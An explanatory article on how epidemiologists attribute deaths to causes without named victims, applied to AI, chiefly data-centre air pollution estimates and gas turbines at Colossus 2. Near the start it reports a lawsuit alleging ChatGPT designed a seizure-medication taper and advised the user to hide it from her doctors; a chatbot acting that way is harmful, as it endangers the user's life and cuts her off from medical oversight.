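# Counting deaths and harms from AI when no victim can be named

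## How a death can be attributed to a cause when no victim is known

Epidemiologists often attribute deaths to a cause without knowing who died of it. Most of the deaths that governments attribute to air pollution are counted this way. The basic arithmetic dates from research on smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s, and with some adjustment it also applies to AI systems. A system that millions of people use, or that pollutes the air they breathe, can change their death rate by an amount too small to detect in any one person's case.

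Some deaths linked to AI have a known victim. Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, and in October her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. The court has not yet decided what caused her death.

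A month later, a team at MIT estimated that air pollution from generating electricity for data centres led to about 650 premature deaths across the United States in 2023. MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality* doesn't name the 650 people because nobody could identify them. Wan is an identified victim, a known person whom something has harmed or puts in danger. The 650 are statistical victims, people who count as harmed in an estimate but whom nobody can name. Diffuse harm is harm that reaches many people as small added risks, so that researchers can estimate the total without identifying the victims.

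Death certificates would not identify the 650, because causes of disease generally leave no specific signature in the body, as *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* (Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues, 2024) points out. Even for smoking and lung cancer, where the link is very strong, a tumour caused by smoking looks like one that would have grown anyway. Fine particles from power plants can bring on heart attacks, strokes and lung disease, all of which also kill many people who breathe clean air.

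### The baseline

Researchers can compare the number of deaths that happened with the number that would have happened without the AI system, or without whatever else is under study. The second number is called the baseline, or counterfactual. Epidemiologists call the thing under study the "exposure", whether it is smoke, a drug or a chatbot. Nobody ever observes the baseline, so researchers have to estimate it from a model or a comparison group, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose.

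Rigaud and colleagues insist that the two totals being compared must describe the same population at the same time. Suppose a city builds a road, and someone compares pollution-related illness ten years later with illness before the road was built. Cars will also have changed in that time, so the comparison mixes the effects of the road and the newer cars. Comparing deaths before and after a chatbot's launch would have the same problem.

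The baseline must also be specified. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that a share of deaths "due to" an exposure is hard to interpret until somebody specifies which intervention would remove the exposure and what would follow from that intervention. Levine was responding to a dispute over how many deaths obesity causes, and argues that better data and statistical models cannot fill this gap. The gap is wide for chatbots because, without them, a person with a worrying symptom might search the web, see a doctor or do nothing. Whether the same chatbot looks harmful or helpful could depend on which of these it is compared with.

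Air pollution researchers have an easier task because "less pollution" is at least a definite idea, but they too have to choose a baseline. *Premature mortality and years of life lost attributable to ambient air pollution*, which compares Israel with Europe, uses the World Health Organization guideline of 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, so its total excludes any harm from concentrations below that level.

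### From a relative risk to a number of deaths

The relative risk (RR) is the risk among people exposed to something, divided by the risk the same people would have had without it. An RR of 1 means no effect, 1.05 means a 5% higher risk, and 0.95 a 5% lower risk. Researchers can't observe the same people both using and not using a chatbot over the same year, so they compare users with non-users who resemble them as closely as possible.

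In 1953 Morton Levin, who was working on smoking and lung cancer, published a formula that turns a relative risk into a share of all cases. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*, show where it comes from. Let B be the risk of death if nobody were exposed, and let p be the share of people who are exposed. Exposure lifts those people's risk from B to RR × B, an increase of (RR − 1)B each. Spread over the whole population, that comes to an extra risk of p(RR − 1)B, and the total risk is B + p(RR − 1)B. Divide the extra by the total and B cancels out:

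attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

The attributable fraction is the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure. The formula needs only two inputs, the proportion of people exposed (p) and the relative risk (RR), because the baseline risk (B) cancels. A survey can supply p and a medical study can supply RR, and the two need not come from the same people.

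Suppose 100,000 people die in a country in a year, a fifth of the population uses a certain product, and using it raises the risk of death by 5%. Then p(RR − 1) is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, and the attributable fraction is 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%. About 990 of the deaths are therefore attributable to the product.

The 990 extra deaths are hard to identify among all the deaths of users. Users are 20% of the population and a little more than 20% of the dead, about 20,790 people, of whom some 19,800 would have died that year anyway. The attributable fraction among the exposed, which is the share of exposed people's deaths caused by the exposure, is (RR − 1)/RR. Here it is 0.05/1.05, or just under 4.8%, so the odds are 20 to 1 against any given user's death being one of the extra ones. An investigator with all 20,790 medical files could do no better than those odds unless the files held something that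 identified the cause.

A rarer and more dangerous product can produce exactly the same total:

| | Common, weak exposure | Rare, strong exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people exposed | 20% | 1% |
| Relative risk | 1.05 | 2 |
| Deaths among exposed people | about 20,790 | about 1,980 |
| Attributable deaths | about 990 | about 990 |
| Attributable fraction among the exposed | 4.8% | 50% |

The two products are equally bad for a health ministry adding up deaths, but very different for the family of a dead user. The 50% in the last row also has a legal meaning, which belongs in the discussion of regulators and courts. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* recommends always splitting the population figure into how common the exposure is and what it does to exposed people, since only the second tells a researcher how much of the disease the exposure explains. The table also shows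 that a high relative risk is a poor guide to the size of a problem, because a mild effect on a fifth of the population causes as many deaths as a doubled risk in one person out of a hundred.

### When exposed people differ from everyone else

Levin's formula assumes that B is the same for everybody, meaning that exposed people would have had the same risk as the rest of the population if nobody had been exposed. That is often untrue. Smokers drink more than non-smokers, and people who ask a chatbot about chest pain may well have more chest pain than people who don't. Epidemiologists call it confounding when something else affects both who gets exposed and who gets ill.

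Good studies correct for confounding and report an adjusted relative risk, which compares like with like. It is tempting to put that cleaner number into Levin's formula, and many people do. The result is still biased. Ferguson and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented population in which physical inactivity makes people more likely both to have high blood pressure and to fall ill:

| Group | Share of population | Risk of disease | Risk without high blood pressure |
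|---|---|---|---|
| Active, normal blood pressure | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Active, high blood pressure | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Inactive, normal blood pressure | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Inactive, high blood pressure | 15% | 30% | 20% |

Averaged over the groups, 15% of people get the disease. Without high blood pressure, 12% would, so the true attributable fraction is 3/15, or 20%. High blood pressure multiplies the risk by 1.5 among both active and inactive people, so the adjusted relative risk is 1.5. With 45% of the population exposed, Levin's formula gives 0.225/1.225, or 18.4%, which is too low. The formula applies the 50% increase to the 12% risk that the whole population would have without high blood pressure, but the people who have it would still have a 13.3% risk without it, because so many of them are inactive. Using the unadjusted relative risk of 1.83 gives 27%, which is too high because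 it includes some of the harm caused by inactivity.

The epidemiologist Olli Miettinen found a version that avoids the problem. It replaces the share of the population that is exposed with the share of cases that is exposed, written p_c:

attributable fraction = p_c(RR − 1) / RR

The number of cases attributable to an exposure is the number that occurred among exposed people, multiplied by the fraction of those that would not have occurred without the exposure. This calculation requires no assumption about anyone's baseline risk. In the example, 60% of the people with the disease have high blood pressure, so the attributable share of all cases is 0.6 × 0.5/1.5, or 20%, which is the right answer.

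Miettinen's formula also has a condition, that the relative risk must be the same in every group. Ferguson and colleagues change one number in their example, so that high blood pressure triples the risk of inactive people instead of raising it by half. The true attributable fraction is then 38.5%. With the overall relative risk, Levin's formula gives 31% and Miettinen's gives 34.6%. Miettinen's gives the correct fraction only with the relative risk for exposed people, which studies seldom publish.

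Studies seldom publish p_c either, which is why Levin's older formula is still in use. The Global Burden of Disease project, the best-known attempt to rank the world's health risks, uses it. Ferguson and colleagues suggest calculating p_c from the exposed share of the population and the unadjusted relative risk, which papers often print next to the adjusted one.

The bias is usually small compared with the uncertainty in the relative risk itself, but it could be large for personal use of AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) reports survey data in which American adults aged 60 and over are among the most likely to use AI rarely or never. If users are younger than non-users, their baseline risk of dying is lower than the population's, whereas in the blood pressure example it was higher. Levin's formula with an age-adjusted relative risk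 would then overstate the deaths from personal use of AI.

### Excess deaths and deaths brought forward

The phrase "would not have occurred", used so far, is unclear when applied to deaths, because everybody dies. A harmful exposure changes when people die, so the number of victims depends on how one counts these changes in timing.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, found that textbooks used the same term for different quantities. An excess case is one that would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure. An etiologic case is one that the exposure helped cause, including deaths it only brought forward. Etiologic cases therefore include all excess cases and many others.

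Suppose a study follows 100 people until all of them have died. An exposure brought 30 of the deaths forward by five years and did not affect the other 70. Without the exposure, all 100 people would still have died before the study ended, so there are 30 etiologic cases and no excess cases. If the study had ended earlier, the excess cases would have been those of the 30 who had died by then but would otherwise still have been alive. The excess count therefore depends on when the study ends. The etiologic count doesn't measure how much time each person lost, so a death brought forward by five minutes counts the same as one brought forward by five years.

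Greenland and Robins give an extreme example of this, Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies. Before modern life support, rabies killed everyone who developed symptoms, so all of these deaths are etiologic. But 120 years after infection, all of the victims would have been dead anyway, so the number of excess deaths by then is zero.

It would be natural to respond that the etiologic count is the one that matters and researchers should report it. Usually they can't. Take another example from Greenland and Robins, in which soldiers receive radiation at a nuclear weapons test and 24 of them develop leukaemia within 20 years. A perfect comparison group shows that 18 cases would have occurred without the radiation. That leaves six excess cases, a quarter of the total. Two quite different biological stories fit these numbers:

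- The radiation "aged" everybody by five years, so that each leukaemia arrived five years early. Six of the 24 cases came in the last five years of the study and would otherwise have fallen after its end. Those are the excess cases, but the radiation harmed all 24 men.
- The radiation caused mutations in six men, who developed leukaemia as a result. The other 18 cases had nothing to do with it.

The etiologic share is 100% in the first story and 25% in the second, even though the data are identical. A study of a million soldiers would give more precise figures but leave the same ambiguity. Mortality data alone cannot show how many deaths an exposure brings forward, even if they come from a randomised trial (Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues, 2020, *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost*). A trial shows how many people died by each date in each group, but not when a particular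 person in one group would have died in the other.

To get any further, researchers need to know the mechanism, and occasionally they do. In many outbreaks of food poisoning, nobody could have caught the infection without eating the food, so every case is both excess and etiologic. When the mechanism is unknown, the excess count serves as a minimum for the etiologic count. Columbia University's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* explains that textbooks describe the excess fraction as a lower bound for the etiologic fraction. It also warns that researchers often hope to interpret their result as the etiologic fraction when they have probably calculated the excess fraction.

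The relative risk can also mislead, because many studies report a ratio of death rates (deaths per year among people still alive) where the formulas above call for a ratio of risks (the share of people dead by a certain date). The two ratios are close for rare outcomes over short periods but can differ widely for common ones. Greenland and Robins give an example in which an exposure halves everyone's remaining life and death rates stay constant over time. The exposure doubles the death rate, so (RR − 1)/RR gives 50%. It hastens every death, so the etiologic share is 100%. The excess share is only 27% by the average unexposed person's date of death.

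Official estimates face the same problem. In 2010 a British government advisory committee on air pollution estimated that long-term exposure caused 29,000 premature deaths a year, but added that pollution might have affected the life expectancy of up to 200,000 people. Envirotech Online's *Poor air quality in UK linked to 200,000 premature deaths* (2010) used the larger number in its headline. That number is defensible as a guess at etiologic deaths, but too high by a factor of seven as a count of excess deaths. The number of etiologic deaths could be even higher. If pollution shortens every life by some undetectable amount, then every death in the country is attributable to it, a possibility that *Analysis of air pollution mortality in terms of life expectancy changes* takes seriously.

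People who produce such figures know about the problem. Two critics attacked a World Health Organization project on air pollution for its "premature deaths", and the researchers replied in Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017), *Response to: Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants*. They called the number reasonable "albeit ambiguous", said they had never meant it to refer to identifiable individuals, and agreed that many more people probably share the burden than the calculation counts. MIT's 650 seems best read the same way. It measures the pollution's total effect on mortality, expressed as a number of deaths, and the number of people whose lives were shortened could be far larger.

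### Years of life lost

Héroux and her colleagues preferred to measure years of life lost, which is how much longer people would have lived without the exposure, summed over everyone. In the example of the 100 people, 30 lost five years each, so the total is 150 years, even though the excess count for the same group was zero.

This measure avoids the problem in the leukaemia example. Greenland and Robins point out that estimating the average loss requires only a survival curve for exposed people and a good estimate of the curve they would have had without exposure. Finding a sound comparison group is hard, but that difficulty is routine in epidemiology, and nobody has to guess at a mechanism. Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, confirms that the estimated total is unbiased if the study is otherwise valid and the exposure never protects anyone. Estimating how many years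 were lost by people who died at 60, or how many were lost to lung cancer rather than heart disease, again depends on causal assumptions that no data can test.

Researchers still tend to calculate years of life lost from estimated deaths. The comparison of Israel with Europe multiplies the premature deaths in each age group by the average remaining life expectancy at that age. This assumes that people killed by pollution would otherwise have lived as long as others their age, which may overstate the loss if pollution mostly kills the frail. Morfeld's result suggests that the total is more reliable than its breakdown by age.

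Years of life lost is the better measure when exposure is long and everyone eventually reaches the outcome. Air pollution is the standard example. The British committee estimated that 340,000 years of life are lost to it each year, a figure that stays the same whether 29,000 people lost nearly 12 years each or 200,000 people lost 1.7. The measure also distinguishes causes that kill at different ages, which a count of deaths does not. Tay-Sachs disease kills in early childhood and Huntington's disease usually in adulthood, so more years of life are usually lost to Tay-Sachs per death, even though the etiologic fraction is close to 100% among people with either condition.

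For other questions a plain count of deaths works well. When doctors give a drug during labour, what matters is whether the baby is alive at the end of delivery, so Greenland and Robins consider excess deaths the right measure. A plain count also works for road crashes and suicides over a period of about a year, because few of the people who die that way would have died of something else within the same year. The excess and etiologic counts are then nearly equal. There is also a moral objection to counting only years of life lost. A shelter that saves a homeless man from freezing may give him only a few more months if he is dying of alcoholism, but Greenland and Robins think a large share of deaths from homelessness would still deserve public concern. They conclude that no single measure is best everywhere, and later work gives little reason to disagree.

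### Gross harm and net effect

Many AI systems hurt some people and help others, sometimes through the same feature. Gross harm is the number of people a system makes worse off, ignoring those it helps. The net effect is the harm it causes minus the harm it prevents, measured against a stated baseline.

The formulas above give only the net effect. A chatbot might persuade 500 people with chest pain to go to hospital, where doctors save them, and reassure another 500, who stay at home and die. The death rate among users would be the same as without the chatbot, so the relative risk would be 1 and the attributable fraction zero, even though the gross harm would be 500 deaths. Columbia University's guide mentions this kind of cancellation as one reason excess and etiologic fractions differ. Death rates alone cannot show how much harm has been cancelled out, but they can set bounds on the number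 of people harmed, a method that matters most for driverless cars.

Levin's formula also applies when a system prevents more deaths than it causes. In the earlier example of a country with 100,000 deaths and a fifth of its people exposed, a relative risk of 0.95 gives −0.01/0.99, or −1.01%, which means that about 1,010 more people would have died without the product. Greenland and Robins treat the absence of a protective factor as a cause, so a claim that an AI tool saved 1,010 lives raises the same questions as a claim that it caused 1,010 deaths, including who the people were, how much longer they lived and what would have happened otherwise.

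### Personal and ambient exposure

The remaining distinction is between personal and ambient exposure to AI. Parikh and colleagues borrow it from research on air pollution, where "ambient" refers to pollution in the shared air and "personal" to the amount one individual takes in. Personal exposure to AI means using a system oneself, such as by asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure means being affected when others use it. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked other patients first, or have an insurance claim go through an AI system. Parikh and colleagues apply the term "ambient" to algorithms and institutions, but it fits smoke from a power plant that serves a data centre at least as well.

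The methods described so far suit personal exposure because users can be compared with non-users, but the comparison is difficult. Adolescents prone to depression may turn to chatbots for support, in which case users would be more depressed than non-users even if chatbots had no effect. The product also keeps changing, so a year of "chatbot use" may cover several models. Important effects could also be very small. Parikh and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. If that use raised the risk of death by 0.1%, it would account for 57 of every 100,000 adult deaths, but no realistic study could detect an increase that small (a relative risk of 1.001).

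When exposure is ambient, hardly anyone is unexposed. Non-users can't serve as a clean comparison group if other people's use of AI alters the news they see or the care they get. When everybody is exposed, p equals 1 and Levin's formula simplifies to (RR − 1)/RR, so the estimate depends entirely on a relative risk that researchers cannot measure by comparing exposed with unexposed people. They have to compare places or periods with more and less exposure, or use a figure from an earlier study that did so. For power plant pollution, at least, decades of studies provide such figures.

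## Deaths from the air pollution of data centres

To reach the MIT estimate of about 650 deaths in 2023, researchers started with the electricity that data centres use, worked out which power stations generated it, and added up what those stations emitted. They then used a model of the atmosphere to estimate the change in air pollution where people live. Finally, they applied a concentration-response function, a formula taken from population studies that converts a change in pollution into a change in death rate. The main estimates all use this method, but they differ in which power stations are counted and which formula is used.

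### From electricity to dirty air

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, combined two large simulations. The first represents the American grid, with more than 10,000 generators, and calculates each generator's output and the power flows between regions for every hour. The team ran it for 2023 with and without the data centres' demand. The run without that demand is the baseline, so any generator that produces more in the other run is responding to data centres.

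The generators that meet new demand for electricity are often gas plants, according to the MIT Climate Portal, but the mix varies by place and hour. New demand in Virginia is likely to raise output in the Ohio Valley, which has a higher proportion of old, dirty plants.

These plants emit nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, which do most of their damage after reacting with other substances in the air. Over hours or days they combine with ammonia, much of it from farms, to form fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5). Some of these are small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. Nitrogen oxides also help to form ozone in summer sunlight, though in winter they tend to remove it. The second simulation models these reactions and how the wind carries the pollution. Chen and co-authors calculated an extra 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air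 in most places, averaged over the year, with local peaks of about 0.2. The American legal limit for the annual average is 9.

The deaths occur mainly away from the data centres. Virginia and Texas had the largest demand for electricity from data centres, but their death rates from this pollution were only about half those of most Midwestern states. Iowa, Kansas and South Dakota had some of the highest rates. In that part of the country, coal plants generate more power when demand rises, and ammonia from farms turns their emissions into particles. Edwards (2026) reports in *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* that the absolute number of deaths is highest in the densely populated parts of the Northeast, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest.

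### From dirty air to deaths

The usual concentration-response function for fine particles is short:

deaths = population × death rate × (1 − 1/exp(β × ΔPM))

ΔPM is the change in fine particles. Epidemiologists estimate β by following large groups of adults for years and comparing death rates in cleaner and dirtier places. The term exp(β × ΔPM) is a relative risk, so the part in brackets is Levin's formula with everybody exposed.

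The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on β, which sets how much the death rate rises with fine particles. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s screening tool, COBRA, uses a low value of 0.00639 and a high value of 0.01133. An extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre would raise the death rate by 6.6% with the low value and by 12% with the high one. In a region where 100,000 people die each year, an extra 0.05 micrograms, the middle of the range that Chen's team found, would cause 32 extra deaths a year with the low value and 57 with the high one. For someone with a 1% chance of dying that year, the risk would rise by three to six in a million.

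For increases this small, the curve is practically a straight line, so doubling the extra pollution doubles the extra deaths. The total is the same whether a million people breathe an extra 0.1 micrograms or two million breathe an extra 0.05.

Chen and colleagues estimated 513 deaths from fine particles, with a 95% interval of 469 to 557, and 137 from ozone, with an interval of 90 to 183. The first interval extends only about 9% either side of the estimate, which is roughly what one might expect if it covers little beyond the statistical error in a single concentration-response function. It is certainly too narrow to cover the choice between functions, because COBRA's two values of β differ by a factor of nearly 1.8. A change of that size would turn 513 into about 910 or 290.

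The estimate could also be wrong if the grid model has the wrong plants responding to demand, or if the figures for data centre demand are wrong. The make-up of the particles could matter too, because the standard functions treat all fine particles as equally harmful. The blogger Andy Masley, in *A crash course on US air pollution*, mentions a study which found that particles formed from coal plants' sulphur dioxide were about twice as harmful as average. The figure of 650 is best taken as "several hundred".

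### Average and marginal emissions

Two other American estimates use a simpler method for the grid. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, calculated the share of each region's electricity that goes to data centres and assigned them the same share of emissions from every power plant in the region. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, multiplied each facility's consumption by its region's average emissions per unit of electricity. Both use average emissions, whereas Chen's team looked for marginal emissions, the change caused by the additional demand.

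The average and marginal estimates can differ a lot. Suppose a region gets half its electricity from nuclear plants and half from gas, and the nuclear plants already run at full power. The average unit of electricity causes half as much pollution as a unit from gas, but any extra unit comes from gas, so the marginal estimate is double the average one. In a region where coal plants run at full power and gas plants meet the extra demand, the marginal estimate could be lower than the average one. It could be close to zero when wind and solar farms are producing more than the grid can use, a case that *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes.

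For the United States in 2023, marginal emissions seem to have been worse than average. Edwards reports that data centres accounted for 3.8% of electricity generation but 5.3% of the deaths from electricity. If 650 deaths are 5.3% of the total, the total is about 12,300, and 3.8% of that is about 470. Han and colleagues, using regional averages, estimated 433 deaths for the same year. The choice of marginal or average emissions may not explain the whole gap between 650 and 433, because the two teams also used different air models and data centres may cluster in regions with dirtier power. Some of the agreement between 470 and 433 could therefore be luck.

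| Estimate | Year | Emissions counted | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | Marginal | 650 |
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | Average, plus backup generators | 433 (320–546) |
| Muller | 2025 | Average | about 460, inferred from dollars |
| Han and colleagues, low growth | 2028 | Average, plus backup generators | 705 (529–880) |
| Han and colleagues, high growth | 2028 | Average, plus backup generators | 1,262 (947–1,576) |

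The right method depends on the question. Average emissions give each user of the grid a seemingly fair share of the total, and the shares add up to 100%. Marginal emissions are suited to comparing the current situation with a baseline that has no data centres. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) is about carbon and uses average emissions, but it recommends the marginal approach for deciding where and when to run a new facility.

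The marginal method works less well over longer periods, because a data centre that runs for twenty years also affects which power plants get built or closed. Han and colleagues note that growing demand is already delaying the closure of some coal plants. But in an International Energy Agency projection, renewables meet 45% of the world's data centre demand through 2035, with gas at 25% and nuclear at 20%. A model that holds the 2023 fleet of power plants fixed leaves out both the delayed closures and the changing mix of energy sources.

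### The 2028 projection and the dollar figures

The often-repeated figure of 1,300 deaths a year is Han and colleagues' high-growth projection for 2028, rounded up. It assumes that American data centres will use 580 terawatt-hours that year, more than three times their 2023 consumption. The low-growth projection is 705 deaths. Both projections use emissions forecasts that reflect regulations as of May 2018, and Han's team acknowledges that this is a source of substantial uncertainty. The first version of the study, from December 2024, projected health costs of over $20 billion a year by 2030, and a later version changed the date to 2028.

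Backup diesel generators account for only 32 of the 433 deaths in 2023. That estimate assumes they emit 10% of what their permits allow; in Virginia that year they emitted about 7%. A long regional blackout could push their emissions far higher.

Masley argues that people easily misread this study as evidence of a large national problem, and the study's estimates support the point. Data centres caused about 1.3% of the health costs of burning fuel in American power plants, factories and buildings in 2023, and would cause 3.5% in the high-growth projection. Masley puts American deaths from outdoor air pollution at about 83,000 a year, and 650 deaths would be less than 1% of that. These small shares are a good reason not to treat data centres as a leading cause of air pollution deaths, but they don't reduce the estimate of 650 deaths, and the data centres' share is growing quickly.

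Muller's headline figure for 2025 is $24.6 billion in damage, but about $20 billion of that comes from greenhouse gases and only $4.59 billion from local air pollution. The total drops to $9.9 billion if carbon is priced at $50 a ton instead of $190. Muller doesn't report deaths, but values each one at about $10 million (the "value of a statistical life"), so the local air pollution figure implies some 460 deaths, or somewhat fewer after adjusting that value for inflation.

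These totals cover everything data centres do, including storing photographs, processing payments and streaming films, not only AI. Muller puts AI's share of their energy use at 15%, based on a 2025 review for an International Energy Agency programme. Applying that share to the 2023 estimates would attribute about 65 to 100 deaths to AI. This is a rough guess, because nobody has measured the share facility by facility, and the share has probably risen since. In Muller's data, 121 cryptocurrency mines use 20% of data centre electricity, more than the 15% attributed to AI, and cause a quarter of the damage.

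The health damage also depends on where the computing is done. Han and colleagues simulated shifting work among one technology company's 13 American sites. Scheduling it to minimise health damage cut that damage by 26% and left carbon emissions almost unchanged, while scheduling it to minimise carbon emissions made the health damage 3% worse. Sulphur dioxide does much more harm per ton when it is emitted upwind of a city, whereas the harm from carbon dioxide doesn't depend on where it is emitted.

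### The turbines at Colossus 2

Two of these difficulties do not arise with Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's AI data centre near Memphis. It exists to run AI, and its electricity comes from gas turbines on a known site in Southaven, Mississippi, about 1.6 kilometres from the Tennessee border. By July 2026 the turbines had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts. Mississippi let them run as temporary "mobile sources", exempt from the permits power plants need.

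Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellite readings to look for the turbines' pollution. They measured nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the site and subtracted readings over similar land 10 to 20 kilometres away. They then compared each 2026 difference with those for the same hour and date in 2024 and 2025. Between April and July, the difference was larger than in the earlier years by about half the earlier level over the site. In August and September, the increase was more than twice as large.

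A second satellite made it possible to compare the site with 655 other urban locations in the United States. Southaven scored 4.63 on a measure of how unusual the change was, and nowhere else scored above 1.82. The pollution grew as the company added turbines, and it spread in the direction of that year's winds. Two nearby power plants could have produced it only by emitting about 75 times as much as they did. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee and most of them Black. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away.

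This is strong evidence that one AI facility changed the air over a city. The estimate of deaths comes from a separate and much less direct calculation. Qiang's team used the types of turbine and their operating hours to calculate that the fleet emits about 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. They then used an air quality model to estimate how much of this becomes fine particles and who breathes them, and arrived at an estimate of 4.4 deaths a year.

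A different air model gave 6.0, mostly because that calculation assumed that the exhaust leaves at ground level. The first model gives 5.4 on the same assumption. Replacing the concentration-response function with one from a more recent study of American adults had a bigger effect, raising the estimate from 4.4 to 8.5. These figures all leave out ozone, particles that the turbines emit directly, and the effects of nitrogen dioxide itself, such as childhood asthma.

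The 4.4 deaths are measured against a world without the turbines. If Colossus 2 had taken the same electricity from the regional grid, coal plants would have supplied some of it. Per unit of electricity, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do 3.6 times as much damage as the grid's. But when Qiang's team also counted sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the turbines and the grid did about equal damage in their main model. So the turbines may have caused several deaths a year compared with having no data centre, but hardly any compared with running it on grid electricity.

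### When pollution controls are worth their cost

Fitting selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to the turbines at Southaven that lack it would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. SCR uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Fourteen of the turbines already have it, but the others produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the nitrogen oxides.

Whether SCR is worth the money depends on whose deaths are counted and over what period. For a new turbine, Qiang and colleagues divided the value of the harm SCR would prevent by the cost of installing and running the SCR. A result above 1 means the benefits exceed the cost.

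| Period counted | Harm in all states | Harm in Mississippi only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.18 | about 0.03 |
| 2 years | 0.33–0.34 | about 0.06 |
| 30 years | 1.49–1.62 | 0.27–0.29 |

(The two smallest figures follow from the study's finding that counting every state multiplies the benefits about 5.5 times.)

SCR is expensive to buy and prevents a little harm each year, so its benefits take nine or ten years to match its cost. Mississippi allows a mobile turbine to stay for less than 12 months, and the federal limit for temporary turbines is 24 months. Judged over one such stay, SCR doesn't look worth the money, but the turbine keeps running after it leaves. The company that leases out the Southaven turbines writes off their cost over 25 years, and one of its contracts elsewhere could last 18 years. If each regulator considers only the stay it is asked to approve, a turbine could move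 from site to site for decades without anyone finding SCR worth installing.

Counting only deaths within the state has a similar effect. Only 18% of the estimated deaths occur in Mississippi, compared with 35% in Tennessee and 47% further away. Mississippi would bear the cost of requiring controls while most of the benefit went elsewhere, so even a 30-year calculation is inadequate if it counts only the benefits within Mississippi.

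The 30-year result is otherwise fairly robust. It stays above 1 after allowing for the ammonia that escapes from SCR equipment, and discounting future benefits at 3% a year instead of 7% raises it to between 2.1 and 2.4. With the newer concentration-response function it reaches about 3, but the one-year and two-year results are still below 1.

### Multiplying tiny risks by large populations

An extra risk of three in a million is far smaller than the risks people notice or plan around. Some people therefore object to multiplying it by a population of hundreds of millions and reporting hundreds of deaths. They argue that if the risk is negligible for each person, it is negligible for the population as a whole.

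This argument is flawed because any harm becomes negligible if it is divided finely enough. Muller counted about 2,800 data centres in operation, so 650 deaths a year would average less than a quarter of a death per data centre. Dismissing each data centre's share as negligible dismisses all 650 deaths without showing that any of them didn't happen.

Multiplying a small individual risk by a large population adds little uncertainty when the expected number of deaths is large. If a million people each run a one-in-a-million risk, the expected number of deaths is one, but there is a 37% chance that nobody dies. If the expected number is 650, and the individual risks are correct and independent, chance alone would usually keep the real number within about 50 of that figure. The weak point is the estimate of the individual risk, particularly whether a risk that small exists at all.

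### The no-threshold assumption

All of the estimates above assume that fine particles have no safe level, so any increase raises the death rate. Han and colleagues note that the EPA makes the same assumption. If there were a safe threshold at the legal limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, most of the 513 deaths would disappear from the estimate, because most Americans breathe air cleaner than that.

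The data centres' 0.05 micrograms adds to the pollution already in the air, typically between 5 and 10 micrograms. The harm therefore depends on whether a little more matters at that level, which epidemiologists can test by studying people who live with it. Di, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population*, followed about 61 million older Americans and found that death rates rose by 7.3% for each additional 10 micrograms. Among people breathing less than 12 micrograms, the legal limit at the time, the increase was 13.6%. If that is right, death rates rise more steeply with added pollution in cleaner air, the opposite of what a threshold would produce. Masley describes the same pattern in the wider research.

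These studies are observational, and Medicare records don't show who smokes, so confounding could explain part of the effect. Researchers also can't test an increase of 0.05 micrograms directly, so they compare people whose exposure differs by several micrograms and assume that risk changes smoothly between those levels. There is some reason to assume this even if every individual has a threshold, because people's tolerance varies and at any time some are ill enough to be close to their limit, so a small increase pushes a few of them over it.

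The strongest institutional caution about such calculations comes from radiation research. In 2012 the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) advised against estimating how many people will fall ill by multiplying very low doses by large numbers of people, when the added dose is no larger than natural background radiation. It accepted that health authorities may need such projections to compare options, but said they should apply the method consistently, take full account of the uncertainties, and treat the projected cases as no more than "notional".

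If this advice carried over directly to air pollution, it would cover data centres, since they add about 1% to the particles people already breathe. But the clearest evidence on radiation and cancer comes from doses many times larger than a year's natural background, so estimates for very small doses extend the line relating dose to risk well below the data. The data on fine particles come from the concentrations people live with, which makes the no-threshold assumption considerably safer for air pollution, though the slope of the line is still uncertain.

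UNSCEAR's distinction between comparing options and predicting cases is still useful. An error in the assumed slope between exposure and deaths would change the estimated deaths from every data centre by about the same proportion, so it would seldom change which of two sites appears cleaner. But it could change whether a pollution control is worth its cost. If fine particles were half as deadly as Qiang and colleagues assumed in their main calculation, the 30-year return on SCR would fall from about 1.5 to less than 0.8.

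## Health advice from chatbots, and what people would have done instead

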